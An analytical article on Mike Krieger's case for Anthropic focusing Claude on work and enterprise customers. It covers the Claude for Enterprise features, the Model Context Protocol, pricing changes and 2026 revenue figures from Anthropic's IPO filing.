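# Mike Krieger on Anthropic's enterprise focus and Claude for Enterprise

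## Who Mike Krieger is and why he chose work over a general assistant in 2024

Mike Krieger is a software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram and later became the first chief product officer of Anthropic, an American AI company. While in that post, from May 2024 to January 2026, he argued that Anthropic should build AI for work and sell it to companies and software developers, instead of trying to build a general assistant that everyone carries on their phone. He explained his reasons at length in the 9 September 2024 episode of Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge.

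### Anthropic and Claude in May 2024

Former OpenAI executives and researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI more safely. By the time of the interview, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products that are worth the hype* (2024), the company had billions of dollars in funding, with Amazon as a leading backer, and some of its staff seriously worried that AI might destroy humanity. Its main product is Claude. The name refers both to a family of large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text, and to the chatbot people use to ask those models questions.

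Anthropic offered Claude in two forms. Software developers paid for the API (application programming interface), which let their programs send text to a Claude model and get an answer back. Anthropic explained when it opened Claude to Canada that developers could use the API to build the models into their own applications, websites or services. Everyone else used the chatbot, free or by subscription. Willison (2024), in *1st May 2024*, an entry on his software blog, found that the free version of the new iPhone app allowed about five prompts before a five-hour wait. For $20 a month, a user got five times the capacity and access to Opus, the largest Claude model. Several competitors had released phone apps long before Anthropic did, as The Verge noted in *Instagram’s co-founder is Anthropic’s new chief product officer*.

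On the same day as the app, 1 May 2024, Anthropic launched the Team plan, a subscription for companies. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app* gives the price as $30 per user per month, with a minimum of five users. Members could send more messages than individual subscribers, and an administrator could manage accounts and billing in one place. The plan's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, was 200,000 tokens. Tokens are short pieces of words, and 200,000 of them are enough for a long contract or several research papers. Anthropic promised that links to code repositories and customer databases would follow within weeks. In September 2024 it added an Enterprise plan for large organisations, and it calls the two plans together Claude for Work.

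Anthropic was already leaning towards business before Krieger arrived. Dario Amodei, its co-founder and chief executive, had told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were enterprises, and that they cared a lot about a model not behaving unpredictably or making facts up. When Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment on 15 May 2024, Amodei said Krieger's experience would help the company find new ways for people to use Claude, "particularly in the workplace", as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer* reported. Six days later, when it named a new finance chief, Anthropic (2024) wrote of its "strong enterprise momentum". Krieger therefore gave a product designer's reasons for a course that Anthropic had largely set already.

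Krieger's focus on work was not exclusive. Anthropic also hired him to bring Claude to a wider audience, and NBC Washington interpreted his appointment as a move to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT for both businesses and consumers. He had built one of the most popular phone apps in the world, which would have made him an obvious person to lead a consumer push.

### From Instagram to chief product officer

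Krieger started Instagram with Kevin Systrom, and the two sold it to Facebook in 2012 for $1 billion. As Instagram's chief technology officer, he saw the app grow to one billion users and ran an engineering team of more than 450 people, according to The Hindu. He left in 2018. A few years later he and Systrom built Artifact, a news app that used machine learning to recommend articles. They worked on it for about three years and had it on the market for one year. In January 2024 they announced that they would close it because too few people used it. Yahoo bought the technology that April and rebuilt Yahoo News on it.

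Artifact's trouble with distribution, or how a product reaches people, is relevant to what came next. Nilay Patel, the host of Decoder, suggested to Krieger that the app had tried to be a new channel for web pages that publishers had already designed for search engines. Krieger thought this was about right. Readers who followed a link to a local newspaper often saw a sign-in box and a newsletter pop-up before any news. Breaking stories started on X, and Artifact tended to get the round-up a day later. The app's quality depended on things that other companies controlled, a problem Patel raised again when they discussed AI on phones.

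Krieger told The Verge that after Artifact he wanted the working life of a founder without starting another company. Joel Lewenstein, an old friend who had built his first iPhone app with him at college, was Anthropic's head of design and introduced him to the company. Krieger found a very strong research team and product work that had barely begun. *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, from Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, puts the product and engineering group at about 30 people when he joined. By the time of the Verge interview, a little over 100 of Anthropic's 700 or so employees worked on product, and Krieger compared the company to a crab with one enormous claw. BGR reported that he had also cited Anthropic's focus on "trustworthy AI systems" as a reason for joining.

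Anthropic's *Introducing Labs* announced on 13 January 2026 that Krieger was moving to Labs, the company's internal group for experimental products, and that Ami Vora would replace him as head of the product organisation. He became a "member of technical staff" and co-lead of Labs with Ben Mann, according to Field (2026), in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*. His remarks from 2026 therefore come from someone who helps lead experimental product work, and no longer from the executive in charge of Anthropic's products.

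### The case he made on Decoder

Patel pointed out to Krieger that Google was shipping its Gemini models on its own phones and Apple was about to do the same with a set of features called Apple Intelligence. He said that in the history of computing, the free product that comes with the operating system usually does very well. Three months earlier, Fortune (2024) had described a reported deal to put ChatGPT into the iPhone's software, with Apple still talking to Google about Gemini. An iPhone owner might soon have a capable chatbot without installing anything.

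Krieger agreed that a built-in assistant would be hard to displace, even for a company whose model was better at some particular task. He had heard start-ups pitch a superior Siri (Apple's voice assistant) that people would open with the iPhone's programmable button, but he did not believe in it, because people use whatever takes one click. He cited Instagram, which offered users something to do with a photo after taking it and never tried to replace the phone's camera. By the end, about 85 percent of photos came from the phone's library and 15 percent from the app's own camera. Convenience also helped Instagram. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that when people put a filter on an Instagram photo, they used the app's own filters more than 90 percent of the time, since those were closest to hand. Convenience favours whoever owns the screen the user is already looking at, so trying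 to be "Siri plus plus" was "a hard place to be" for an independent company.

He said that software for work has a much better record against built-in rivals. Apple includes a free word processor, Pages, with its computers, yet Google Docs and the note-taking tool Notion thrive. An outside company can win by working across every kind of device, supporting one activity in more depth, or having a new idea of how the work should be done. It can also take on work that larger companies avoid because it seems hard to scale, such as tailoring a product to one customer.

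The examples are weaker than they seem. Notion is independent, but Google Docs belongs to one of the biggest platform owners. Its success against Pages is evidence that a product can beat one that comes with the device, but much weaker evidence that a small company can beat a large one. Offices also have default software. A firm that runs on Google's or Microsoft's software already has a supplier that can put an assistant into every document and inbox, one click away from employees, just as Siri is for phone owners. Krieger's answer has to be depth, making Claude so much better at a job that a company will pay for it on top of what it already has.

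Krieger gave his next reason in the part of the interview about copyright. A group of authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books, and Patel asked whether a product could ever be good enough for people to accept how its makers had built it. Krieger replied with a question he used to ask his teams at Instagram: what problem are you solving? He said a text box that answers anything is "a technology and the beginnings of a product". Help with code solves a definite problem, and he used Claude for it himself to save time. Somebody he had just spoken to used it to soften angry messages to colleagues. He said that for a company offering an "anything box", everything is "potentially either under threat or problematic". He thought it better for a company to decide what it wants to be good at, then enter each new use with some care about who gains from it.

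This is a sensible account of disputes over how Claude is used. Claude produced only text and code in 2024, so musicians and film-makers had less to fear from it. But the authors objected to the training, which a narrower product does not change. Krieger said in the same interview that most of Claude's training data came from crawling the web, and the coding helper and the general chatbot run on the same models. Focusing on a defined problem can also leave some people worse off, and a tool that writes code well enough to sell to companies raises the question of what happens to programmers. Claude.ai was itself an anything box in 2024, where subscribers could ask any question, so Krieger was describing where Anthropic would put its effort, not a limit on what customers could do.

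The last reason was financial. Patel pointed out that Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion in the past year and asked what product could earn a return on that. Krieger answered that Claude was then an assistant, or a sidekick, as colleagues put it, and that the large opportunity was in making it a coworker. Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Krieger's test was whether he could email Claude a task and, an hour later, get back something better than the chatbot's immediate answer because Claude had looked things up, tried again and criticised its own draft.

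By Krieger's account, many of the obstacles were mundane. A coworker needs an identity in the company's systems, permission to see some things and not others, coordination with colleagues, and a way to correct mistakes. Large organisations have these needs, and the Enterprise plan, launched between the recording and the broadcast, was a first step towards meeting them.

Patel asked if all this would cost $20 a month, and Krieger thought the price could be much higher. At $20 a month, $7 billion in annual revenue would take about 29 million subscribers, each paying $240 a year. Krieger said he would be happy with an AI coworker that did a quarter of what a person does, provided a company could run several together. He gave no salary figure, but if that person cost the employer $80,000 a year, a quarter of the work would be worth up to $20,000, more than eighty times the subscription. He expected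 Anthropic to charge first by usage, as the data-software companies Snowflake and Databricks do, and later by the value of what Claude had accomplished.

In September 2024, his evidence was anecdotal. Customers complained that they had reached their usage limits. One kept two Claudes running in separate browser windows. Others wrote that they were preparing a brief for a paying client and would gladly spend another $100 to finish it on time. These anecdotes are decent evidence that some professionals valued the existing assistant at several times its price, but weak evidence about the value of an AI coworker, which did not exist yet. A high value to the customer also does not guarantee a high price. If several companies offer agents of similar quality, competition will lower the price, and buyers will keep much of the $20,000.

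### ChatGPT as the counterexample

Patel then asked whether any consumer AI product could earn that kind of money without being part of a phone's operating system. "I have to believe yes", Krieger said. ChatGPT was regularly second in Apple's App Store, and he supposed its business was healthy. He imagined other consumer products succeeding by combining language models with shopping, recommendations or dating, and ruled out only trying to be a better Siri.

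The concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. ChatGPT was a general chatbot from an independent company, not a shopping or dating app, and millions of people had gone out of their way to install it on phones that came with an assistant. The comparison with Instagram's camera fails here because being the default protects a product only while it is good enough. Few people wanted to replace the iPhone's camera because it was good, but Siri in 2024 was not. *Apple’s New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quickly overtook Apple's assistant, and quotes the analyst Avi Greengart calling the old Siri "relatively programmatic and limited". The article also shows that Krieger had reason to fear Apple's advantage, since the rebuilt Siri can draft an email using notes and other personal details already on the device, which an outside app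 has a harder time accessing.

A better reason for Anthropic to stay out of that contest was that another company was already winning it. Krieger came close to saying so when he described his approach to strategy. He likes a method called "playing to win", in which a company first defines winning and then decides where to compete. He said Anthropic did not have the biggest team and added, "We're not the biggest chat UI by usage" (UI, user interface, here means the chatbot). It had to choose. As an example, he said his colleagues had agonised that morning over a decision to make the next generation of models excellent at one thing and only decent at another, and he was having them sign a short document to accept the trade-off. He did not name the two things. Asked about building a search engine, the consumer market that OpenAI was then entering, he called it "less core" to Anthropic's plans.

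Read this way, Anthropic's choice of work over a general assistant looks more like the ordinary, reasonable caution of a company in second place or lower than a discovery about AI products. But Krieger also said that Anthropic didn't have the most used AI model, which means it trailed with developers and businesses too. Being behind in both markets doesn't by itself explain why it chose work. In his account, only the idea of Claude as a coworker explains why a customer would pay so much more at work than at home. Yet he admitted that in September 2024, preparing Claude for a complex task often took as long as a person would need to do it.

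## What Claude for Enterprise offered and how it connected to company data

Krieger told The Verge that the new Enterprise plan looked like "a bunch of unexciting acronyms", and listed SSO, SCIM, data management and audit logs. He cared about them because they would let companies use Claude for deeper work. They were also a start on the permissions and identity work that an AI coworker would need, which he had called "way less sexy than people think". Before a company lets software read its contracts and source code, it wants to know who is using the software, what they can access and how to check their activity afterwards.

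SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic introduces Claude Enterprise plan with double context window, enhanced security* (2024) covered the launch on 4 September 2024. The next day, Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *Anthropic joins OpenAI in going after business customers* that it had happened "yesterday". Anthropic's own announcement, *Claude for Enterprise* (2024), is now dated 10 September, six days after SiliconANGLE's report, so that cannot be the launch date.

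### The acronyms

Single sign-on (SSO) lets employees log in to Claude with the company account they use for other software. Without it, each person has a separate Claude password, which they might reuse elsewhere or enter on a phishing site. Domain capture lets the company take control of Claude accounts that use its email domain. Otherwise, an employee who signed up with a work address could keep uploading company files to an account that nobody at the company manages.

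Role-based permissions limit what each person can do in the shared workspace, and a company can name a primary owner with overall control. These controls reduce the risk that a junior employee changes a security setting or opens something meant for another department. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) connects Claude to the company's staff directory, adding accounts when people join and removing them when they leave. SSO can stop a former employee from logging in, but without SCIM somebody has to remember to delete the account. An audit log records who did what, which helps security staff start investigating a leak and gives auditors evidence that the company follows its own rules.

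Two of the four items on Krieger's list, SCIM and audit logs, were missing on launch day. Anthropic promised them "in the coming weeks". Without audit logs, a bank that had to prove who had looked at which records could not have relied on the plan that week.

These controls also did little to set Anthropic apart. Lazzaro judged the plan to be about the same as ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI had launched a year earlier. ChatGPT Enterprise had grown from 150,000 users in January 2024 to 600,000 in April. Anthropic still needed the controls because large companies would not consider a chatbot without them.

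Early customers included the software company GitLab, the image-generation company Midjourney, and the consulting firms Boston Consulting Group and North Highland. Midjourney used Claude to summarise research papers, answer questions about user feedback and revise its moderation policies. A director at North Highland told SiliconANGLE that a pilot had "unlocked thousands of hours" within months, but did not explain how the firm had counted them. Testimonials from launch customers are weak evidence of savings, but they show the range of tasks companies were trying Claude on.

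### How much 500,000 tokens can hold

Anthropic's clearest advantage over ChatGPT Enterprise was the context window. The Enterprise plan offered 500,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 on Claude's other plans and 128,000 in OpenAI's product. But Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take 2 million, as the analyst Andy Thurai pointed out in Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Enterprise with 500K context window, GitHub integration, enterprise security*.

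A larger context window matters because Claude can only use what is in it. If a program is too big to fit, an engineer has to guess which files are relevant and may leave out the one that contains the bug.

Constellation Research said the 500,000-token window could hold 200,000 lines of code. That works out at 2.5 tokens a line, which is too few for most programs. Even a short line such as "total = price * quantity" has five parts, and each normally takes at least one token. Blank lines and lone brackets lower the average, but rarely by enough. By August 2025 Anthropic was advertising 100,000 lines for the same window, or 5 tokens a line. At 10 tokens a line, a common rule of thumb, the window would hold 50,000 lines, and fewer after leaving room for the question and answer.

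The launch announcement mentions only "medium-sized codebases", which is vaguer than the bigger number but less likely to be wrong. Lazzaro quoted the same phrase the day after the launch, so it was not a later replacement for that number.

Anthropic's claim that the window could hold "dozens of 100+ page documents" was also generous. Anthropic's *What is the maximum prompt length?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 500,000 tokens would hold about 1,250 pages, or twelve documents of 100 pages each.

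The larger window also depended on the model: in August 2025 Enterprise customers got it with Claude Sonnet 4, but the more powerful Opus models still had 200,000 tokens, so customers could not use them for very long documents. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* now lists 1 million tokens for the newest models on every paid plan, including individual plans, so the window is no longer a reason to choose Enterprise.

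### One engineer's question, from login to log entry

The other main feature of the launch was a connection to GitHub, where many companies store their code. Anthropic released it as a beta for early Enterprise customers, four months after promising Team customers such a connection within weeks.

Suppose an engineer wants to know why her company's checkout software sometimes charges a customer twice. Anthropic's *Use the GitHub integration* describes the steps she would take today. She logs in to Claude through her company's single sign-on (SSO), opens a project (a workspace with its own reference files) and chooses GitHub as a source. If the repository is private, a GitHub administrator must first give the Claude app access to it. If her company also requires SSO on GitHub, she has to authorise Claude there separately. Until she does, the company's private repositories will not appear in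 her list, even though GitHub shows as connected.

She then selects the files and folders for the checkout software. Claude receives their names and contents from one branch, meaning one version of the code. It does not receive the history of changes or the discussion around proposed ones, so she can ask how the double charge happens, but not who introduced the bug or when. She also has to press "Sync now" to keep the copy up to date. If a colleague fixes the bug and she forgets to sync, Claude will explain a fault that no longer exists.

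Claude reads the files and answers the user's questions. Anthropic advises users to start with a small part of the codebase and to review Claude's work with their team. Nicholas Lin, an Anthropic product manager, told SiliconANGLE in 2024 that the connection worked especially well alongside coding assistants such as Copilot. Those tools helped programmers write code, while Claude could help them understand how the parts of a large program fitted together.

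The audit log also records her activity. An owner of the company's account can export the past 180 days of entries, but Anthropic says these identify chats and projects only by a code, without titles or contents. To read what she asked, the primary owner has to run a separate data export. Companies can also use the Compliance API, which lets their own monitoring software collect activity records, chats and files from Claude.

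If she later loses access to the repository, its preview disappears from the project. Her earlier conversations remain, including any code Claude quoted in them.

### Gmail, Calendar and Google Docs

On 15 April 2025, when Krieger was still chief product officer, Anthropic extended the same idea to office work. *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) announced that Claude could search a user's Gmail and see their Google Calendar, in addition to reading Google Docs. A salesperson could ask for a briefing before a client meeting, and Claude would look through the correspondence, the calendar invitation and the notes attached to it. A new feature called Research let Claude combine this with several rounds of web searches.

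The Google Workspace connection was in beta for all paying users. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch it on for the whole company before each employee could connect their own account.

This gave Claude a larger part in the search. The engineer using GitHub chose the files herself, while the salesperson could ask a question and let Claude find the relevant emails. Such a search has to handle more text than any context window can hold. At 400 tokens a page, 100,000 pages of company documents contain 40 million tokens, 80 times the capacity of the 2024 Enterprise window.

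Anthropic addressed this, for Enterprise customers only, with an index of the company's Google Docs that an administrator could switch on. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and gives them to the model. Claude might receive twenty pages out of the 100,000. The quality of the answer depends heavily on the search, because Claude cannot use a passage that the search missed. Anthropic added citations within the answer so that users could check its sources. These help a reader catch a misreading, but they do not show whether the search missed a more recent contract in another folder.

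Claude can now also create and edit Google documents, spreadsheets and slides. Anthropic says Claude still reads only the text of files in Google Drive, so it misses, for example, a sales chart pasted into a report as a picture. By default, a user must approve each action Claude takes. In Auto mode, actions can go ahead without approval unless an automated check flags them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions*, connectors respect the permissions that users already have in the other service. An employee who cannot open the salary spreadsheet in Google Drive cannot get it through Claude either. But this protection depends on the company's existing settings. Many shared drives contain sensitive files that anyone in the company could open, and a good search tool makes those files much easier to find.

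### The Model Context Protocol

Building a separate connection for every service is slow. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools. The owner of a service, or a company with its own internal database, writes a small program called an MCP server. The server lists the available actions, such as searching messages or creating a support ticket. Claude picks one, the server carries it out, and the result goes into Claude's context window.

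In June 2025, Krieger, who was chief product officer at the time, explained the thinking behind MCP in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Mike Krieger*. He described a "fake equation" in which the usefulness of an AI product depends on the model's intelligence, its context and memory, and the application around it. MCP was meant to supply the context, which he said was "entirely the difference between a good answer and a bad answer". If he asked Claude about Anthropic's product strategy, it might search the web and return something generic, but with access to internal documents and Slack conversations it could give a much better answer.

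He also had a practical reason. Anthropic's engineers had found that they were rebuilding each integration from scratch, and two of them, whom he named as Justin and David, proposed a shared protocol instead. If five AI products each need to reach twenty services, for example, connecting them separately takes 100 integrations. With a shared protocol, each product and each service adopts it once, which takes 25 implementations.

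Krieger was open about Anthropic's self-interest. "We're not an integrations company", he said, and as the challenger to ChatGPT, Anthropic could not expect other companies to build connections for Claude alone, but they might if the same connections also worked with ChatGPT and Gemini. He compared this to the old software-industry advice to "commoditize your complements", meaning that a company benefits when the things its customers need alongside its product become cheap and plentiful. He credited Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, and Microsoft's Kevin Scott with seeing the value of MCP early.

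This was a sensible approach for a company in second place, but a connector that works with every assistant gives nobody a reason to prefer Claude. In Krieger's equation, if every product has the same context, Anthropic has to win with a better model or application. MCP weakens advantages like the GitHub connection, which Lazzaro listed in 2024 as a reason to pick Claude over ChatGPT. Anthropic still depends on other companies to open up their services, much as Artifact had depended on publishers' web pages.

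Krieger wanted to take the idea further and make everything "scriptable", including Claude's own features. When his wife asked Claude to save a good answer to her project, it could not because Anthropic had not given it access to that function. He preferred scripting to having Claude operate a computer through the screen, which he said had many limitations.

### The plan and its price in 2026

The Enterprise plan now includes Claude Code, a programming agent, and Claude Cowork, which carries out longer office tasks from research to finished documents. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Cowork with ordinary chat for these customers (*Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). The plan now has all the controls that were missing at launch, and customers can also set how long Anthropic keeps their data, hold their own encryption keys and restrict the networks from which staff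 connect. Companies can add connectors for their internal systems through MCP. Anthropic has retired the name Claude for Work but still sells the Team and Enterprise plans.

Anthropic did not publish a price in 2024. A spokesperson told Lazzaro that it depended on the number of users, the volume of queries and the features a company needed. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, customers had been paying a fixed price of up to $200 a month per user, with some usage included, before Anthropic introduced a plan with a smaller fee and separate usage charges in November 2025. In February 2026 it settled on one type of seat at $20 a month.

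That $20 covers access but not usage, which Anthropic charges per token at the same rates developers pay for the API. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, companies must buy at least 20 seats online or 50 through the sales team. The smallest customer therefore pays $4,800 a year before usage charges, and a firm of six would pay for 14 unused seats. Cohen (2026), in *Anthropic's Enterprise plan urged for advisors in Claude roll-out*, reported that the plan gives financial advisers stronger data controls but that smaller firms may struggle with the cost.

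For larger customers, the effect depends on how much people use Claude. A user who consumes $30 of tokens a month now costs the company $50, a quarter of the old top fee, while one who consumes $580 costs $600, three times that fee. Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm helps companies negotiate software contracts, estimated that costs could triple for some customers.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Gizmodo that pooling usage across a company meant "heavy users don't hit walls". However, Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that administrators can still cap spending for each person and for the whole organisation. Companies that buy online pay for usage in advance, and if the credit runs out, Claude stops for everyone until someone buys more. The administrator's page shows the "member-days lost" to spending limits. In October, Anthropic added a shared budget for each team,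 as described in *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026). Krieger's customers had complained about Anthropic's usage limits in 2024, whereas enterprise customers on the new plan set their own limits and pay for each increase.

Krieger had called usage-based billing "the new hotness" in September 2024, and Anthropic introduced it for Enterprise customers fourteen months later, while he was still in charge of product. He had hoped to go further and charge for what Claude accomplished, which he said would align Anthropic's incentives with its customers'. Charging by the token does not do that, because the customer still carries the risk of failure, which Krieger's value-based price would have shifted to Anthropic. If Claude makes three attempts to fix the checkout software, the customer pays for all three, even if none works. Buyers do have some leverage.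 The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts once customers use up the tokens they bought, and that this has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms.

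## Developers and businesses before mass-market consumers, 2025 to 2026

In 2024, Krieger doubted that an independent company could beat the assistant that comes with a phone. In March 2025, while still chief product officer, he gave an interview at HumanX, an AI industry conference, which The Verge published as *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race*. He said he hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible, but that "the critical path" to Anthropic's goals "isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now".

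Anthropic planned to train the best models it could, sell them through the API, and build "vertical experiences that unlock agents", each for one kind of work. The first was Claude Code, a programming tool that Krieger said had gained 100,000 users within a week.

Krieger distinguished work from entertainment more than companies from individuals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO* reported his example of parents who used Claude to manage their children's school calendars. He also saw "dramatic underbuilding" in consumer AI, so he was passing up a market he considered promising. Anthropic could still reach consumers through partners such as Amazon, which had 600 million Alexa devices and used Claude as one of several models behind Alexa+, its new voice assistant. Krieger said that through the partnership, the companies did about a year of work on response speed in three to six months, and that other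 Claude customers got some of the benefit.

In June 2025, Krieger explained on Lenny's Podcast why Anthropic was putting developers and businesses before mass-market consumers. "Consumer adoption is really lightning in a bottle", he said, and he had seen it at Instagram. Anthropic would keep making products that might catch on, but he thought it unwise to base its whole strategy on finding a hit. He had spent much of his first year with banks, insurers and, later, start-ups, although people had expected him to focus on consumer products. Developers already liked Claude, and he wanted to win over other "builders" too, such as a member of Anthropic's legal team who had made software for his own family.

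This is a better argument than the one about phone assistants, because ChatGPT's success does not contradict it. A strategy can be a bad bet even if somebody else won with it, and Krieger had learned from Artifact that a founder with one consumer hit cannot count on another. But hits among developers are hard to plan too. By May 2026 his own group, Labs, had the mission to "find the next Claude Code", as Sources reported. Anthropic, however, could afford many failed experiments while API customers kept paying.

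### The L-shaped platform

In October 2025, Krieger spoke at an event held by Decagon, an Anthropic customer that sells AI agents for customer service. In the interview transcript, *Mike Krieger & Jesse Zhang* (2025), he calls the combination of the API and Anthropic's own products an "L-shaped platform". The long horizontal stroke is the API, which serves companies in fields such as healthcare and finance, and the vertical stroke is the few products that Anthropic develops in depth itself.

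Krieger thought Anthropic had reason to build a product itself if it already knew the field well, as with code, or expected to learn a lot from the product. Claude Code's users showed Anthropic where the model fell short, which helped it develop the next release. Developing Claude for Work had helped Anthropic train the model to make better PowerPoint documents.

Customers also help Anthropic test its models. Krieger said in June that Anthropic gave more companies early access to its latest models because public benchmarks could not replace customers' own tests. He joked about a "Cursor bench", named after Cursor, a code editor that runs on Claude. A company like Cursor can give an old and a new model the same hundred programming tasks and tell Anthropic where the new one did worse.

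At the Decagon event, he also explained that coding and customer service had become the most successful uses because both need a model that can work through many steps and deal well with people. A shopper with a missing parcel, for example, wants Claude to find the order and send a replacement, not just quote the returns policy.

### Which deployments succeed

At the same event, Krieger advised companies to start with people inside the business who use the models constantly. He cited a very large bank whose leaders tried Claude every day and reported faults that Anthropic had not noticed. He said a company should then choose an ambitious but limited first use, measure whether it works, and expand from there. An insurer, for example, could have Claude draft replies to one type of claim and compare a few hundred of them with its staff's replies before trying a second type. Krieger said companies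 often spent the first few months on contracts and getting comfortable, so later projects were much easier.

*Instagram cofounder rips ‘AI FOMO’ that caused a rush to adopt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported Krieger's view that many companies had bought AI two years earlier out of fear of missing out, without defining success. He told customers to look at how many engineers used Claude Code each day because, he said, those figures "don't lie".

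His advice to start small and measure is sound, but daily use is a poor measure. The same article cites a July 2025 study by the research group METR, in which programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI tools. One participant liked to believe the tools had done no harm but conceded that they might have. Today's tools are far better, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but people can still misjudge whether a tool they use every day saves them time. Usage can also be wasteful. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

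In June, Krieger had suggested a better test, which was the value delivered. *Anthropic’s CPO on what comes next*, in Lenny's Newsletter, summarises his view that this matters more than engagement figures, which can mislead. His example was a prototype that took him 25 minutes with Claude instead of six hours.

### Competing with customers

The main objection to the L-shaped platform is that Anthropic's own products compete with companies that build on its models. Claude Code competes with Cursor, and Krieger called this "a really delicate question" at HumanX. Before Claude Code launched, he had phoned Cursor's chief executive and most of Anthropic's other leading coding customers to warn them. He considered the products complementary, since some people used both, and pointed out that Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot had access to the same model as Claude Code.

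The calls were considerate, but they did not make the competition fair. Cursor pays Anthropic's price for every token, while Anthropic only has to cover the cost of running the model for Claude Code. If feedback from Claude Code shapes the next model, that model may also suit Claude Code best. Cursor has since reduced its dependence on Anthropic. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

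A supplier can also cut a customer off. In June 2025 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that Anthropic had withdrawn most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Three months earlier, Krieger had used Windsurf as an example of a rival with the same model. This was a bigger worry for customers than competition from Claude Code, because a company can prepare for a competing product but not for losing its main supplier within a week.

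Anthropic acted differently in August 2026. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion, and OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would end access to its models. Hours later, The State of AI reported, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The site called Anthropic "the lab that invented this move", referring to the cutoff. Anthropic had a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which rents it computing power under a deal that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

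Krieger had a more personal conflict with Figma, which makes software for designing apps and websites. He left its board abruptly in 2026, around the launch of Claude Design, a Labs product that lets people without design training create mock-ups. Figma's share price fell sharply. In May, as co-lead of Labs, he told Sources that Anthropic releases its own products when they "say something new", and that Claude Design served a different purpose from Figma's more polished production work. He said it "would be a tragedy" for Anthropic to have the only product in any field.

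He was right to leave, since a director sees a company's plans and owes it loyalty. His defence is less convincing. Claude Design may do a different job today, but people who make simple mock-ups are also potential Figma customers, and both products will probably expand. Figma could also lose much of its business even if Claude Design never becomes the only design product.

Krieger's advice to start-ups has also held up poorly. In June 2025 he told founders that specialist knowledge of a market should protect them for at least one to three years, and gave legal software as an example. Within a year Anthropic was selling industry-specific tools. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described this as a threat to companies that build on Anthropic's models.

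In an Anthropic case study, an engineer at Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, says he "pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket". After Claude for Legal entered the same market, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. But Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that Spellbook's weekly demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 to 450 after news of Anthropic's legal product. These figures come from Spellbook itself and count demonstrations rather than sales, but they suggest that Krieger may have been right about start-ups surviving.

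### Revenue and customers in 2026

The best evidence on whether this strategy worked comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue for July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

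The published figures divide revenue by how customers pay, which is only a rough guide to who they are. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent came from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions, according to Sacra. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) treats the usage share as enterprise revenue. But that share includes payments from hobbyists with API keys and omits companies' subscriptions to Team seats.

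Customer size is a better guide. In the year to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26 percent, or roughly $230 each, close to the price of a year's subscription at $20 a month. The higher-spending group includes some "prosumers", or heavy individual users, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, but few individuals spend $100,000 a year on software. These figures support Krieger's 2024 prediction that work would command a much higher price than a personal assistant.

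Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were now together paying about nine times as much. This fits Krieger's account of one successful project leading to others, though better models and the spread of coding agents would have the same effect.

Anthropic still depended on a few large buyers. Its five biggest customers provided about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10 percent. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers provided 12 percent each in 2025. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed it. If the guess is right, Claude Code was competing with Anthropic's two largest customers.

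Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Krieger had wanted to avoid competing with the companies that control the phone screen, but in the business market Anthropic relies on cloud providers that also sell competing AI. Fried also reported that 5 to 7 percent of revenue came from customers who broke Anthropic's policies or terms, so enforcing those rules would cost it money.

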